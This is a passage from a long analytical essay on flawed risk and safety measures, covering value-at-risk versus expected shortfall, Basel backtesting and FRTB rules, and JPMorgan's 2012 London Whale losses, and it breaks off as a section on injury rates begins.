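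The manufacturer also scanned every finished battery for debris and wrinkles, and rejected fewer than one per cent. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect. As with the inspector's log of fire doors, the result would have looked much the same whether the batteries were sound or not.

In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig reduced the pressure in the drill pipe to test whether the cement seal at the bottom of the well was holding. The pressure should have stayed down, but it rose repeatedly. The crew attributed this to fluid squeezing the pipe rather than to a failed seal. They then tested a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and counted this as a pass even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, and 11 people died. JPMorgan's staff similarly dismissed risk warnings before the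 bank's trading losses in 2012.

A better instrument would have helped the battery manufacturer. The drilling crew already had a good enough instrument, but they needed to decide beforehand which reading would count as a failure, or to have someone present with the authority to reject their explanation.

Doubts about a result can also disappear as it passes up an organisation. In 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth after a piece of foam had struck its wing at launch. While it was in orbit, engineers had used a computer model to estimate the damage. The model indicated a dangerous level, but they thought it tended to overestimate damage and judged, without much certainty, that the actual level was acceptable. By the time their analysis reached the mission's managers, much of the uncertainty had gone, and the managers took the analysis as confirmation that the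 strike was insignificant.

Rae and Alexander chose cases in which official accounts already gave beliefs about safety an important role, so their study can't show how common uninformative checks are. Thousands of equally uninformative checks may have been followed by no accident. The study's requirement that beliefs stay the same is also too broad on its own, because a thorough inspection of a safe plant should barely change a well-informed manager's opinion. A check is uninformative if that opinion would have stayed the same even if the plant had been dangerous, and usually only an accident reveals this.

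### Do managers already know that the number is poor?

All these accounts assume that somebody believes the number. A more cynical explanation is that managers know it is poor and use it because it protects them. After a disaster, a manager who followed the approved measure can say she did what everyone expected, a defence she would not have if she had relied on her own judgement. Power moved towards this view in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), where he argued that professionals were increasingly managing the risk to their own reputations. Porter's history also fits this explanation, since the Corps of Engineers needed figures it could defend in a hostile hearing.

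Managers' actions before an accident often fit both explanations. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and industry representatives warned officials about deaths in New Zealand that involved foil insulation. The officials held risk workshops and hired consultants, but the final risk register left out workplace safety. Four installers died, two of them by electrocution while fitting foil. The officials may have concluded from this process that the danger was minor, or they may have preferred not to record a danger they weren't going to deal with.

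Rae and Alexander acknowledge that looking back at actions alone can't distinguish reasonable behaviour based on a false belief from negligence by someone who knew the truth. Their method therefore assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed, which rules out the cynical explanation. Asking people afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because honest and self-protective managers would both say they could not have known.

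Better evidence would come from decisions where the number can't protect people from blame. An experiment could have managers use a weak safety score to decide whether to pay for repairs. Half would be told that a good score will excuse them if an accident follows, and half that it won't, with the score equally accurate for both groups. Managers who rely on the score only for protection should largely ignore it when it can't excuse them, while those who believe it should go on relying on it. The surrogation experiments came close to this when they removed the pay and participants still favoured the measure, but they didn't remove protection from blame, and no one's career was at risk.

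Outside the laboratory, people's actions are better evidence of what they believe when their own safety or money depends on being right. The Deepwater Horizon crew were on the rig when they explained away the pressure readings. A defence at a later inquiry would have been little use to them in a blowout, so they probably did believe that the seal was holding. The Australian officials faced no danger from the foil, so their conduct is much weaker evidence of what they believed.

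Both explanations can also be true of the same number. An engineer may know how weak a figure is and report it to protect himself, because the procedure requires one, while a director three levels above him trusts it. Only the director has false confidence, but she is the one who decides whether to keep the plant running.

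## What did value-at-risk tell banks, and what did it leave out?

From the mid-1990s, the number that travelled from a bank's trading floor up to its directors was often value-at-risk (VaR). JPMorgan introduced the measure in 1993. Three years later the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors whose standards many countries write into law, adopted it for deciding how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. (Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.)

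A portfolio's value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that, with a stated probability, it should not exceed over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10m expects to lose more than $10m on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss across a stated share of the worst cases, so the bank's one-day 99% ES is its average loss on the worst 1% of days.

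### A loss just beyond the threshold

Formally, let L be the loss over the period, with gains counted as negative losses, and let p be the confidence level, such as 0.99:

- VaR(p) is the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − p.
- ES(p) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from p to 1.

The integral averages the VaRs at every confidence level above p, which gives the average of the worst 1 − p of outcomes.

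A trader might hold a position with a 99.2 per cent chance of gaining $1m and a 0.8 per cent chance of losing $100m. Selling insurance against a rare event has roughly this pattern.

1. The chance of a loss is below 1 per cent, so the 99% VaR is −$1m, which is a gain. A risk report would show no loss.
2. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes contains the whole 0.8 per cent chance of losing $100m, plus 0.2 per cent from the ordinary days that gain $1m. The 99% ES is (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1)/1, or $79.8m.

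If the possible loss were $1bn instead of $100m, the VaR would still be −$1m (a gain of $1m), while the expected shortfall would be about $800m. But if the loss stayed at $100m and its probability rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent, the VaR would jump from −$1m to $100m.

Suppose a second trader at the same bank holds an independent position of the same kind. The chance that at least one of them loses is 1 − 0.992², or 1.6 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent threshold. In nearly all of those cases one position loses $100m and the other gains $1m, so the 99% VaR of the pair is $99m. Combining the positions therefore appears to create a risk that neither trader's report showed. If the first trader had instead doubled his own position, the VaR would have shown a gain of $2m, although he could then lose $200m on a single event. ES correctly shows the doubled position as riskier, at about $160m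 compared with about $100m for the two independent positions.

A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of a whole never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. ES always has this property, but VaR sometimes lacks it. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) cites later work as showing that VaR is subadditive as long as the variance of returns is finite. Finite variance can't be sufficient, because VaR fails to be subadditive in this example even though the variance is finite. The result is better read as applying to returns whose extreme values become gradually rarer as they get larger, as those on shares tend to, and not to a rare all-or-nothing loss.

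### Forecasts from the 1990s

The trader's probabilities were given, but a real bank has to estimate probabilities from past prices. In *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2000), the economist Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics tested how well four common methods did this. He used them to forecast the one-day 99% VaR of share indices, Microsoft shares, US bonds, oil and the pound through the 1990s, with about 2,500 forecasts for each. He then divided the number of days on which the loss exceeded the VaR by the number expected, about 25. This "violation ratio" should be close to 1, and a ratio above 1 means the method underestimated the risk.

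One of the methods was normal GARCH, which raises its forecast after turbulent days and assumes normally distributed shocks. Danielsson's text gives its ratios of actual to expected bad days as 0.37 to 2.18, though his table shows 2.25 for Microsoft. With 25 bad days expected, ratios of 0.37 to 2.25 mean about 9 to 56 actual bad days.

Danielsson regarded ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. Only 18 of the 72 in his table fall in that range. Even a perfect method would miss it nearly 30% of the time, so some of the misses must be bad luck, but luck can't explain a miss rate of 75%. All four methods overestimated the risk of bonds and underestimated that of Microsoft. Their ranking also changed with the confidence level, so a bank that picked the best method at 95% would have had a poor one at 99%.

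He used off-the-shelf methods and acknowledged that a skilled risk manager could do better for a particular asset. But he tested one asset at a time, which is easier than forecasting the losses of an entire bank.

The forecasts were also unstable. During the Asian crisis of late 1997, GARCH put the one-day VaR of Hong Kong's main share index as high as 19 per cent. The biggest cause of its swings was an 18 per cent rise in the index after the crash, because GARCH treats large gains and large losses as equal signs of danger. A trading desk that strictly obeyed a limit based on these forecasts would have had to keep buying and selling to stay within it. Danielsson heard that many firms smoothed their figures informally, for example by updating part of the calculation only every three months.

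Regulators required a ten-day VaR, and most banks calculated it by multiplying the one-day VaR by the square root of ten. This is correct only if daily returns are normal, independent and equally volatile, and they are none of these. Danielsson thought ten-day figures of $1.5m and $6m were equally plausible for a one-day VaR of $1m. The risk managers he asked knew about the problem but used the rule to meet the requirement. The alternatives were not obviously better. The World Economic Forum's *Why is risk so hard to measure?*, a summary of Danielsson and Zhou's research, reports that the rule was more precise than calculating returns from overlapping ten-day periods.

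### Lower VaR, higher risk

A bank can reduce its reported VaR without becoming safer. Suppose its 99% VaR is $10m and it wants to report $5m. It buys options that cover the part of any loss between $5m and $10m, and pays for them by selling other options that cost it money whenever its losses exceed $10m. Its 99% VaR is now $5m, but if it has sold enough of these options, its rarest losses are larger than before.

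Danielsson described a trade of this kind and pointed out that the rule would allow it, since the rule covers only one point in the distribution of losses. His version assumes that the bank knows this distribution. He admitted this was unlikely, but thought a bank could design a similar trade without that knowledge. A simpler method is to switch to a model that gives a lower figure, as JPMorgan did in 2012. A trader who wants to keep the figure low may still prefer the options, because the new model may not keep giving a low figure the following year.

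Banks that use VaR honestly can also change the risk they are measuring. Danielsson borrowed a comparison from the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who thought risk managers treated markets the way meteorologists treat the weather. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, but a bank may sell assets when it forecasts higher risk, and those sales move prices.

In his account of the Russian crisis of 1998, most large institutions had similar models, built on about five calm years of data. When the crisis came, the volatility of some assets rose two and a half times and many institutions breached their risk limits at the same time. They all moved from volatile assets into stable ones, so prices fell further. Buyers became scarce because the limits had led the institutions that would normally buy to sell as well.

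The stock market crash of October 1987 followed a similar pattern before VaR existed. Many institutions used portfolio insurance, which aimed to cap losses by selling share futures as prices fell. The strategy worked while few others needed to sell, but in the crash these institutions all tried to make the same trades, and the futures market stopped working properly. Regulation played no direct part, so the danger came from the similarity of the strategies rather than from a legal duty to use them.

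From this Danielsson derived a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose." In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure, like the windmills that slow the wind. The corollary is too strong. Danielsson had already dropped "tends" from Goodhart's law, and elsewhere in the paper he accepted that models are reliable in stable periods and useful inside a bank. He also said it was not yet known whether regulation had made any crisis worse, since banks built their own models and might not all sell at once. The two crises support the narrower claim that a limit protecting one institution can fail when many institutions must act on it at the same time.

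### What 2007–08 added

The financial crisis showed how traders who want high returns and low reported risk can end up choosing assets whose risk a model underestimates. A column on the economics site VoxEU calls this error maximisation. It resembles the way the employer with 100 candidates selected for lucky error, except that a trader can repeat the mistake until it threatens the bank.

The column's main example is the collateralised debt obligation, a bundle of loans that banks cut into slices with different levels of risk.

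1. Rating agencies gave some slices AAA, the highest rating, which they did not deserve.
2. Many investors realised that these slices were riskier than AAA company bonds and would hold them only for a somewhat higher return.
3. The higher return attracted less sophisticated investors, who judged risk by the rating alone.
4. Some institutions under tight risk constraints built up very large holdings, and the losses fell on them together.

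The market for these slices was a small part of the financial system, so the column attributes the damage to this concentration rather than the size of the original error. It doesn't estimate how many investors bought for this reason, and some would presumably have wanted the extra return under any risk limits. But the argument explains why a model that is roughly right on average can still do harm, since a tighter limit strengthens the incentive to find the places where the model is wrong.

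In 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, a fall of even seven standard deviations should occur about once in three billion years of trading. One column concludes that Goldman had grossly underestimated its standard deviations.

More data from ordinary days would not have solved this. The column counts fewer than ten episodes of extreme international turmoil in the previous half-century, each with different causes. Backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened, can also give false comfort. If a bank keeps adjusting a model until it fits the past, the good fit reflects those adjustments and may reveal little about the next crisis. Danielsson (2008), in *Blame the models*, thought risk models were useful for frequent small losses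 but not for events that threaten the whole system.

Banks can't rely on the models to warn them either. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017), in *Model risk of risk models*, found that different models gave similar readings in calm periods and diverged in market distress. Agreement between models in calm periods is therefore weak evidence that their readings are right, even though it looks reassuring. Danielsson (2022), in *Perceived and actual risk*, argues that the risk that models report is negatively correlated with actual risk. He illustrates this with a hypothetical price bubble, so the argument is better read as an explanation of how the two could diverge than as a measurement.

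### The case for VaR

Banks had limits before VaR, but the limits were hard to interpret. Rowe (2013), a risk consultant who remembers that period, describes separate limits on bond trading: one on total exposure to interest rates, others on mismatches between bonds of different maturities, and others on holdings from a single issuer. Traders kept asking risk committees for higher limits, and the committees had no real sense of how much risk the existing limits allowed.

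VaR expressed the risk of very different trades in the same unit, so a bank could add up its exposure and senior managers could discuss it with traders. Rowe considers VaR the first effective means of communication between the two groups, but he complains that risk managers oversold it by calling it the "worst case loss". He says a better description would have been "the minimum twice-a-year loss". A director who hears that description is more likely to ask how large the loss might be on those two days.

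His account is one practitioner's recollection, but the benefit he describes doesn't require very accurate forecasts. A committee can use a rough figure to see that one desk is taking ten times the risk of another. The committee would still need a different method to find the trader in the worked example, whose position has no VaR.

The VoxEU column quotes Jan-Peter Onstwedder, a risk manager who accepted the faults of models built on past data but said he needed something practical and objective to measure risk, enforce limits and start discussions. He asked critics to offer an alternative. Rowe's defence supports using value-at-risk to start discussions much better than it supports using it to enforce limits. Once the figure restricts what a trader can buy, he has a strong incentive to look for its errors, which he doesn't have when it only starts a discussion.

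### Basel's test of the forecasts

The Basel rules include a backtest that takes no account of how a bank made its forecasts. A supervisor counts the days in the past 250 on which the bank's losses exceeded its 99% VaR, and the count puts the bank in one of three zones. Danielsson and Zhou give the chance of each result for a correct model:

| Zone | Days with a loss above VaR | Chance if the model is correct |
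|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.22% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.76% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.025% |

The test rarely fails a good model, but a bank whose losses exceed the VaR twice as often as they should still has a 44 per cent chance of a green result. The size of the losses doesn't affect the result. A bank that took on the $100m position again every day would lose $100m about twice a year on average, but would finish about 95 per cent of years in the green zone.

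Danielsson and Zhou calculated how far a bank could understate its VaR and still expect to be in the green zone. The answer depends on how fat the tail of the bank's losses is, which they describe with an index, α. A lower α means that very large losses are more likely. Far out in the tail, doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by 2^α, which is 16 if α is 4 but only 4 if α is 2.

Their approximation gives every bank some room to understate its VaR, even one that wants the full 89.22 per cent chance of a green result. For that bank, the room seems to be an artefact of the approximation, because reporting the true VaR gives exactly this chance and reporting anything lower must reduce it. A bank that will settle for an 80 per cent chance does have some room, about 5 per cent if α is 4 and 10 per cent if α is 2, according to an exact calculation with their tail formula. Their main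 worry therefore still holds, since the test gives more room to banks with fatter tails and so rewards them for taking the risks that matter most. A longer test would help, but a supervisor would have to wait four years for a thousand days of results.

### The move to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee's main fix was to replace the 99% VaR with a 97.5% ES. For the $100m position, the new measure would show a loss of about $31m where VaR showed a gain. ES is also harder to manipulate, because a bank that pushes losses further into the tail still has to include them in the average. The change is much smaller for ordinary share portfolios. Danielsson and Zhou consider a 97.5% ES and a 99% VaR essentially the same in most cases.

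The new measure, expected shortfall (ES), is harder to backtest than VaR. Each day's loss either exceeds the VaR or doesn't, so a supervisor can count the days when it does. ES is an average, so no single day's loss can confirm or contradict it. The worst 2.5 per cent of 250 days is only about six days, and one huge loss among them could mean that the model was wrong or that the bank was unlucky. Unlike VaR, ES is also not "elicitable" on its own, which means there is no scoring rule under which forecasters score best, on average, by reporting it correctly. Anyone testing ES therefore has to make further assumptions.

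Danielsson and Zhou also argue that ES is usually less accurate than VaR. They estimated both measures by historical simulation, which reads them off past returns. They resampled each real US share's history to see how much the estimates varied, and also generated artificial returns for which they knew the correct answer. The table shows the range that contains 99 per cent of estimates when the correct value is 1, with both measures at the 99% level.

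| Data | Days of data | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 1926–2014 | 300 | 0.65–1.49 | 0.63–1.28 |
| US shares, 1926–2014 | 1,000 | 0.74–1.35 | 0.69–1.35 |
| US shares, 1926–2014 | 5,000 | 0.84–1.20 | 0.80–1.24 |
| Artificial, α = 2.5 | 300 | 0.61–2.46 | 0.42–3.42 |
| Artificial, α = 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.74–1.51 | 0.59–2.27 |
| Artificial, α = 5 | 300 | 0.72–1.70 | 0.61–1.82 |

ES was worse every time in the artificial data. With real shares, it was slightly worse in the longer samples but better in the 300-day ones, which are closest to what banks use. The resampling may have made ES look better than it was there, because resampling can't produce a loss larger than the largest in the sample, and those unseen losses make an average hard to estimate.

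The comparison also changes at the levels Basel chose, 97.5% for ES and 99% for VaR. Danielsson and Zhou show that in large samples the ratio of the ES estimate's variance to the VaR estimate's is 4(α − 1)/[5(α − 2)]. ES is therefore less accurate whenever α is below 6, as it was for every share they studied. At the average α of 3.31, its standard error is about 19 per cent larger. That loss of accuracy is modest for a measure that is harder to manipulate. It is also much smaller than the uncertainty both measures share, since with a year of data either could be far too low or far too high by chance alone.

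In short samples, a 97.5% ES may even come out below a 99% VaR, according to the World Economic Forum summary, so switching to ES could reduce the reported risk. The Committee intended banks to calibrate the new measure to a period of market stress, which should raise the estimate but would not make it more precise. Danielsson and Zhou wanted banks to publish a confidence interval with every figure, which the Basel rules did not require. A director who saw "$10m, but possibly $6m or $20m" would at least know how uncertain the forecast was.

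They also proposed estimating a 90% ES, which draws on ten times as many days, and multiplying it by 1.5 to approximate the 99% VaR. In artificial data with 300 days and an α of 3, this narrowed the range of estimates from 0.64–2.16 to 0.69–1.46. But the method uses ordinary bad days to predict very bad ones, so it depends on the tail having the expected shape. For the $100m position, it would give a VaR of about $11m.

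### Adoption in late 2026

The Committee's new rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), let a bank calculate its capital either with its own model, using ES, or with a standardised approach, in which supervisors set the formula and its weights. Bank of Montreal and UBS already operate under the rules. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported in September that both had chosen the standardised approach.

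The EU had postponed the rules until 1 January 2027, the last delay the law allowed, according to an explanatory text from the Council of the EU. In June 2026 the Commission therefore changed the rules themselves for the three years from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* presents the changes as targeted amendments, while The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* treats them as a delay. Both descriptions are partly right. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* explains that the changes include a multiplier to offset the effect on banks that would otherwise need more capital. Parliament and the member governments had up to six months to object.

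The permanent EU rules were still unsettled in December, when Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that traders wanted more credit for diversification across asset types. US regulators had withdrawn their 2023 proposal and issued a new one in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new proposal set no deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in May in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. India's final rules take effect in April 2027. The draft of those rules proposed a simplified standardised approach, according to Kalinga TV's *RBI issues final Basel III market risk capital rules for banks*, so a country can adopt the Basel reforms without asking its banks to model ES.

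Few banks seem likely to choose to use their own models. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reported in October that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage them to do so. A month later, Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported that a further reform, inspired by the American proposal, would probably increase the use of banks' own models only slightly, and only on some trading desks.

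If that is right, the choice between VaR and ES will matter less for capital requirements than the quality of the supervisors' formula. Under a standard formula, a bank can't choose a model that understates its risk, but Danielsson rejected fixed risk weights as well as models in 2000. According to the VoxEU column, a common rule can also turn a small error into a large loss for the whole system, because the many banks bound by it all have an incentive to buy the assets whose risk it underestimates.

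## Why did JPMorgan's risk limits not stop the London Whale losses?

In 2012 JPMorgan, the bank that had introduced VaR, lost at least $6.2bn on a single portfolio of credit derivatives. The unit that held the portfolio had limits on five risk measures and exceeded all of them, with more than 330 breaches between January and April. The fullest public record is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which contains a hearing, a staff report and many of the bank's internal emails. The emails are valuable because they show how staff interpreted their risk figures before anyone knew the outcome.

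### A hedge that tripled in size

JPMorgan held about $400bn more in deposits than it had lent out, and its Chief Investment Office invested the surplus. The unit put most of the money into safe bonds. It also ran a Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which the bank described as a partial hedge against borrowers failing to repay. The portfolio's senior trader in London, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that the press called him the London Whale.

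Iksil traded mainly credit default swaps, which work much like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named company defaults. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) gives the example of an investor who pays $5m a year to protect a $100m bond. The contract's "notional" size is $100m, the amount of cover. Net notional size is the difference between the cover bought and the cover sold. For Iksil's portfolio it was $4bn at the start of 2011, $51bn at the end of that year and $157bn by the end of March 2012. That last figure gives some idea of how much the bank would have to trade to get out, though it could not have lost anything like that amount.

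In December 2011 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief financial officer had told the unit to make the portfolio smaller. They wanted to cut the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Regulators set a bank's minimum capital as a share of this total, and stricter rules were coming. Closing positions was the obvious method, but it cost money. The traders were also supposed to keep trading costs low and preserve the chance of a profit if a company unexpectedly went bankrupt.

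Iksil's proposal in January was an attempt to do all of this at once:

1. Buy more protection on risky companies, which would pay out if one of them failed.
2. Sell protection on safer companies, and use the premiums to help pay for the first position.
3. Rely on the two positions to offset each other, since one gains when the other loses.

Suppose a broad recovery in credit markets costs the bank $100m on the protection it has bought and earns it $90m on the protection it has sold. The net loss is only $10m, so the two positions together look fairly safe. If the protection it has sold earns just $40m, the loss is $60m, and if both positions are three times as large, the loss is $180m. Something like this happened in early 2012, when the protection the bank had bought lost value faster than the protection it had sold.

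The unit also tried to lower risk-weighted assets by changing how the bank calculated them. In mid-January it calculated $20.9bn for the portfolio, while the bank's quantitative researchers had given an average of $40.3bn for December. Changes in the positions may explain some of the gap. But in a March email about priorities, a member of staff warned that the unit could not defend its positions if it had to reduce the portfolio, and wrote, "We need to win on the methodology". Later that month another email mentioned a new increase in risk-weighted assets. The attempt to lower this proxy had tripled the portfolio's size, and the proxy had apparently risen.

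### A new model in the last week of January

The new trades soon pushed the unit's VaR over its limit for four days in a row, and the whole bank's VaR over the higher firm-wide limit. Under the bank's rules, a unit in breach had to "take immediate steps toward reducing its exposure" unless everyone responsible for the limit agreed to an exception. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the firm-wide limit. Meanwhile, the unit pressed for approval of a new VaR model that one of its analysts had built.

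The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an email in which the writer asked a colleague to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", the team that had to approve the new model. In another email, an employee estimated that the model would put the unit's VaR at about $76m, when the reported figure was over $115m. He expected approval the following Monday and added, "Limit issues should therefore cease".

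The new model came into use on 30 January and cut the unit's VaR by about half, although the unit had not sold anything. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67m to $129m.

Some staff seem to have believed that the new model was better, and one wrote in January that it had "a much better explanation" for recent movements in VaR. Wanting to get under the limit therefore doesn't prove that the unit acted in bad faith. A bank should be able to replace a poor model even when it is over its limit, but the unit could have cut its positions first and argued about the model afterwards, as the bank's rules seem to have required.

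The model also had little expertise or testing behind it. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate findings, notes that the analyst who developed it had never built a VaR model before, worked for the traders and felt rushed. None of this broke the bank's policy. Parts of the model were untested, and someone had to load key trading data into it by hand every day.

### Dividing by the sum

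In early 2013, the bank's own task force reported a mistake in the spreadsheets. The model used relative daily changes in rates to estimate volatility. The analyst had meant to calculate each change by subtracting the old rate from the new one and dividing by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum.

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the average is 105 and the change is 10/105, or 9.5 per cent. Dividing by the sum instead gives 10/210, or 4.8 per cent. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halves every change and therefore the volatility.

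The error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, even though the VaR also fell by about half. The task force thought the error had probably lowered the VaR but could not tell by how much. It didn't know whether the error affected every instrument or when it had entered the calculation, and changes in the correlations between positions would have offset some of the effect. The January estimate of $76m was already a third below the reported figure, but that doesn't help to separate the error's effect from the method's, because the spreadsheet may have contained the error by then.

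Forensic Legibility's *case 088*, an anonymous summary, claims that people disputed whether the mistake was accidental. The task force treated it as an accident, and hurried work with hand-copied data would be enough to explain it. The failure to catch the mistake is more telling than its cause, because the traders would probably have checked the spreadsheet line by line if a new model had suddenly doubled the unit's VaR.

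JPMorgan kept changing its risk model after the scandal. Better Markets' *jpmorgan switches risk model again after whale loss* reproduces a 2013 news story about a new formula, at least the fourth since January 2012. The bank said the latest change made an insignificant difference to average VaR. Even so, a director who wanted to compare the portfolio's risk over those fifteen months would have had to ask for all the figures to be recalculated using the same formula.

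### The warning that staff called "garbage"

The model change doesn't fully explain why the bank failed to act, because another of its risk gauges gave an alarming result in February 2012. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, the gauge showed that the bank could lose $6.3bn on the trades, and a key risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The eventual loss was $6.2bn.

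This gauge was the comprehensive risk measure, which banks calculated for capital purposes. It estimates the loss that a credit portfolio should exceed in only one year in a thousand. The $6.3bn figure was therefore not a forecast, and its close match with the outcome is mostly coincidence. Either the estimate was right and JPMorgan was extraordinarily unlucky, or even the bank's most alarming figure was too low. The measure probably also left out much of what made the final loss so large, which was the cost of selling to traders who knew the bank had to sell.

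The risk manager was sceptical of the result because it was two or three times what he had seen before. A sudden jump can come from a faulty calculation or from a real increase in risk. The portfolio was on its way to tripling in size that quarter, so he should have expected roughly that large an increase.

By a rough conversion, the bank's $6.3bn risk estimate was about three times the loss implied by its new VaR model. The unit's VaR was a one-day figure at the 95 per cent level. If daily results were normal and independent, multiplying it by about 30 would give a one-year figure at the 99.9 per cent level. The average VaR of $67m under the new model then implies a loss of about $2bn, and the $129m under the old model implies about $3.8bn. Neither assumption is true of credit derivatives, and the VaR covered the whole unit while the $6.3bn covered only the portfolio. Even so, a threefold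 gap should have made someone ask which figure was wrong. Staff seem to have accepted the low figure with too little checking and rejected the high one in the same month.

Rae and Alexander gave this episode as an example of checks that change nobody's mind. JPMorgan's measure did show the danger, unlike the scans of Boeing's batteries, so it isn't clear that a better measure would have helped.

### The one limit that managers obeyed

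More than 330 breaches in four months is about four every trading day, so the total presumably includes limits that stayed broken for weeks. Staff who see the same breach every morning may stop paying attention to it. The task force also found that the limits applied to the Chief Investment Office as a whole, which managed about $350bn of bonds, and that none applied specifically to the credit portfolio or its size.

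Zeissler and colleagues identify one limit that the unit's managers did take seriously. It capped the unit's potential loss if every credit spread widened by a tenth. A credit spread is the extra interest investors demand for the risk of default, and a spread of 2.00 per cent, for example, would widen to 2.20 per cent. The portfolio breached this limit on 22 March. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, found out the next day and ordered the traders to stop trading at once.

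Drew's order shows that a limit could work at JPMorgan, but it doesn't explain why this one worked when the others hadn't. By late March the traders were also reporting losses and the portfolio's size had alarmed her, so the breach may have prompted her order without being the main reason for it.

It also came too late to prevent most of the loss. In April the unit's position in its main index of safer companies was $82.2bn, equal to 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index. Even a correctly calculated one-day VaR captures little of the risk in a position that takes months to sell. Iksil's trades were also large enough to move the prices that he and the risk models relied on. After newspapers reported the positions on 6 April, other investors traded against the bank, and its losses kept growing until December.

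### Losses that the daily reports missed

Managers should have been able to see the losses in the daily results, whatever they thought of the risk models, but the traders understated them. Dealers quote a lower price at which they will buy a credit derivative and a higher price at which they will sell it. Many firms value their contracts at the midpoint, but Julien Grout, the junior trader, used whichever price favoured the bank. Two groups reviewed his valuations, and neither objected.

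On a recorded call on 16 March, one of the traders described the growing gap between their valuations and realistic ones as "getting idiotic". The unit first reported a loss of $5.7m for 10 April, then corrected it to $394.7m. On 13 April, when the strategy had already lost more than $1bn, Dimon told investors that the affair was a "tempest in a teapot".

On 10 May the bank announced a loss of about $2bn since the start of April. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later pointed out that the quarterly report the bank filed that day had stated that its disclosure controls were effective. In July the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660m because it no longer believed that the traders had valued their positions in good faith. In 2013 it paid British and American regulators a total of $1.02bn.

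### What the bank and the traders said

In May 2012 Dimon said that the unit had taken more risk than the bank had realised because the new model was inadequate. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* similarly summarises the task force's later report, saying that operational errors in the model masked more than $6bn of losses. That claim can't be right as stated, because a VaR model estimates possible losses and doesn't record actual ones, and most of the $6.2bn came after Drew had stopped the trading. The task force also criticised the trading strategy and the unit's managers. The Senate investigators put far more weight on the breaches that managers had tolerated and on the pressure to make the figures look better.

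Drew told the hearing that members of the London team had hidden the portfolio's true risks from her. The valuations support the claim that losses were hidden from her, but they are weaker evidence that the risks were, because the limit breaches and the portfolio's growth were in the bank's own records.

Iksil has since said that senior managers devised and approved the strategy and that he carried it out. His emails from January 2012 partly support this. In one he wrote that the best course was to "let the book simply die". In another he wrote that "notionals become scary" and then asked what he should do. But he had also proposed the expansion, so he did more than carry out the strategy. US prosecutors agreed not to charge him. They indicted Grout and Javier Martin-Artajo, Iksil's manager, but dropped the case in 2017 after deciding they could no longer rely on Iksil's evidence.

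### Would a correct VaR have stopped the trades?

*JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate* reports that experts disagreed about how much blame VaR deserved as soon as the loss became public. Without the spreadsheet error, the new VaR might have been close to the old one, and the unit might have stayed over its limit through February. But the bank had responded to a similar breach in January by raising one limit and replacing the model, so another month of breaches might have led to another exception.

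Risk measurement worked in the January breach. The old model gave a high figure when the traders took on more risk, and the figure reached people with the power to stop them. Governance failed, because the bank let the unit keep adding positions while it was over its limit, and let an analyst who worked for the traders build the model that would measure their risk. The bank had also given the traders three conflicting goals without ranking them.

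Some of the failures were in measurement. The spreadsheet halved the changes, Grout's valuations were too generous, and none of the limits measured how long the portfolio would take to sell. More accurate figures would have made the danger harder to deny. Honestly reported daily results might have mattered most, since managers who disputed every risk model would have found it harder to dispute a loss of several hundred million dollars in March.

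The two kinds of failure were connected, because the rush to escape a limit helped produce the faulty model. But they need different fixes. Correcting the formula would have taken minutes and left the traders just as free to look for another model the next time they went over a limit.

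## What do low accident rates say about the risk of a disaster?

JPMorgan's staff explained away several alarming risk figures. In oil refineries and on drilling rigs, the safety figure that managers watched most closely often gave no warning of the accident that destroyed the plant, because it counted accidents of a different kind.

### The recordable injury rate

American firms must record any work injury or illness that needs more than first aid, causes someone to lose consciousness, or leads to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. The recordable injury rate, also known as the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), is:

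recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

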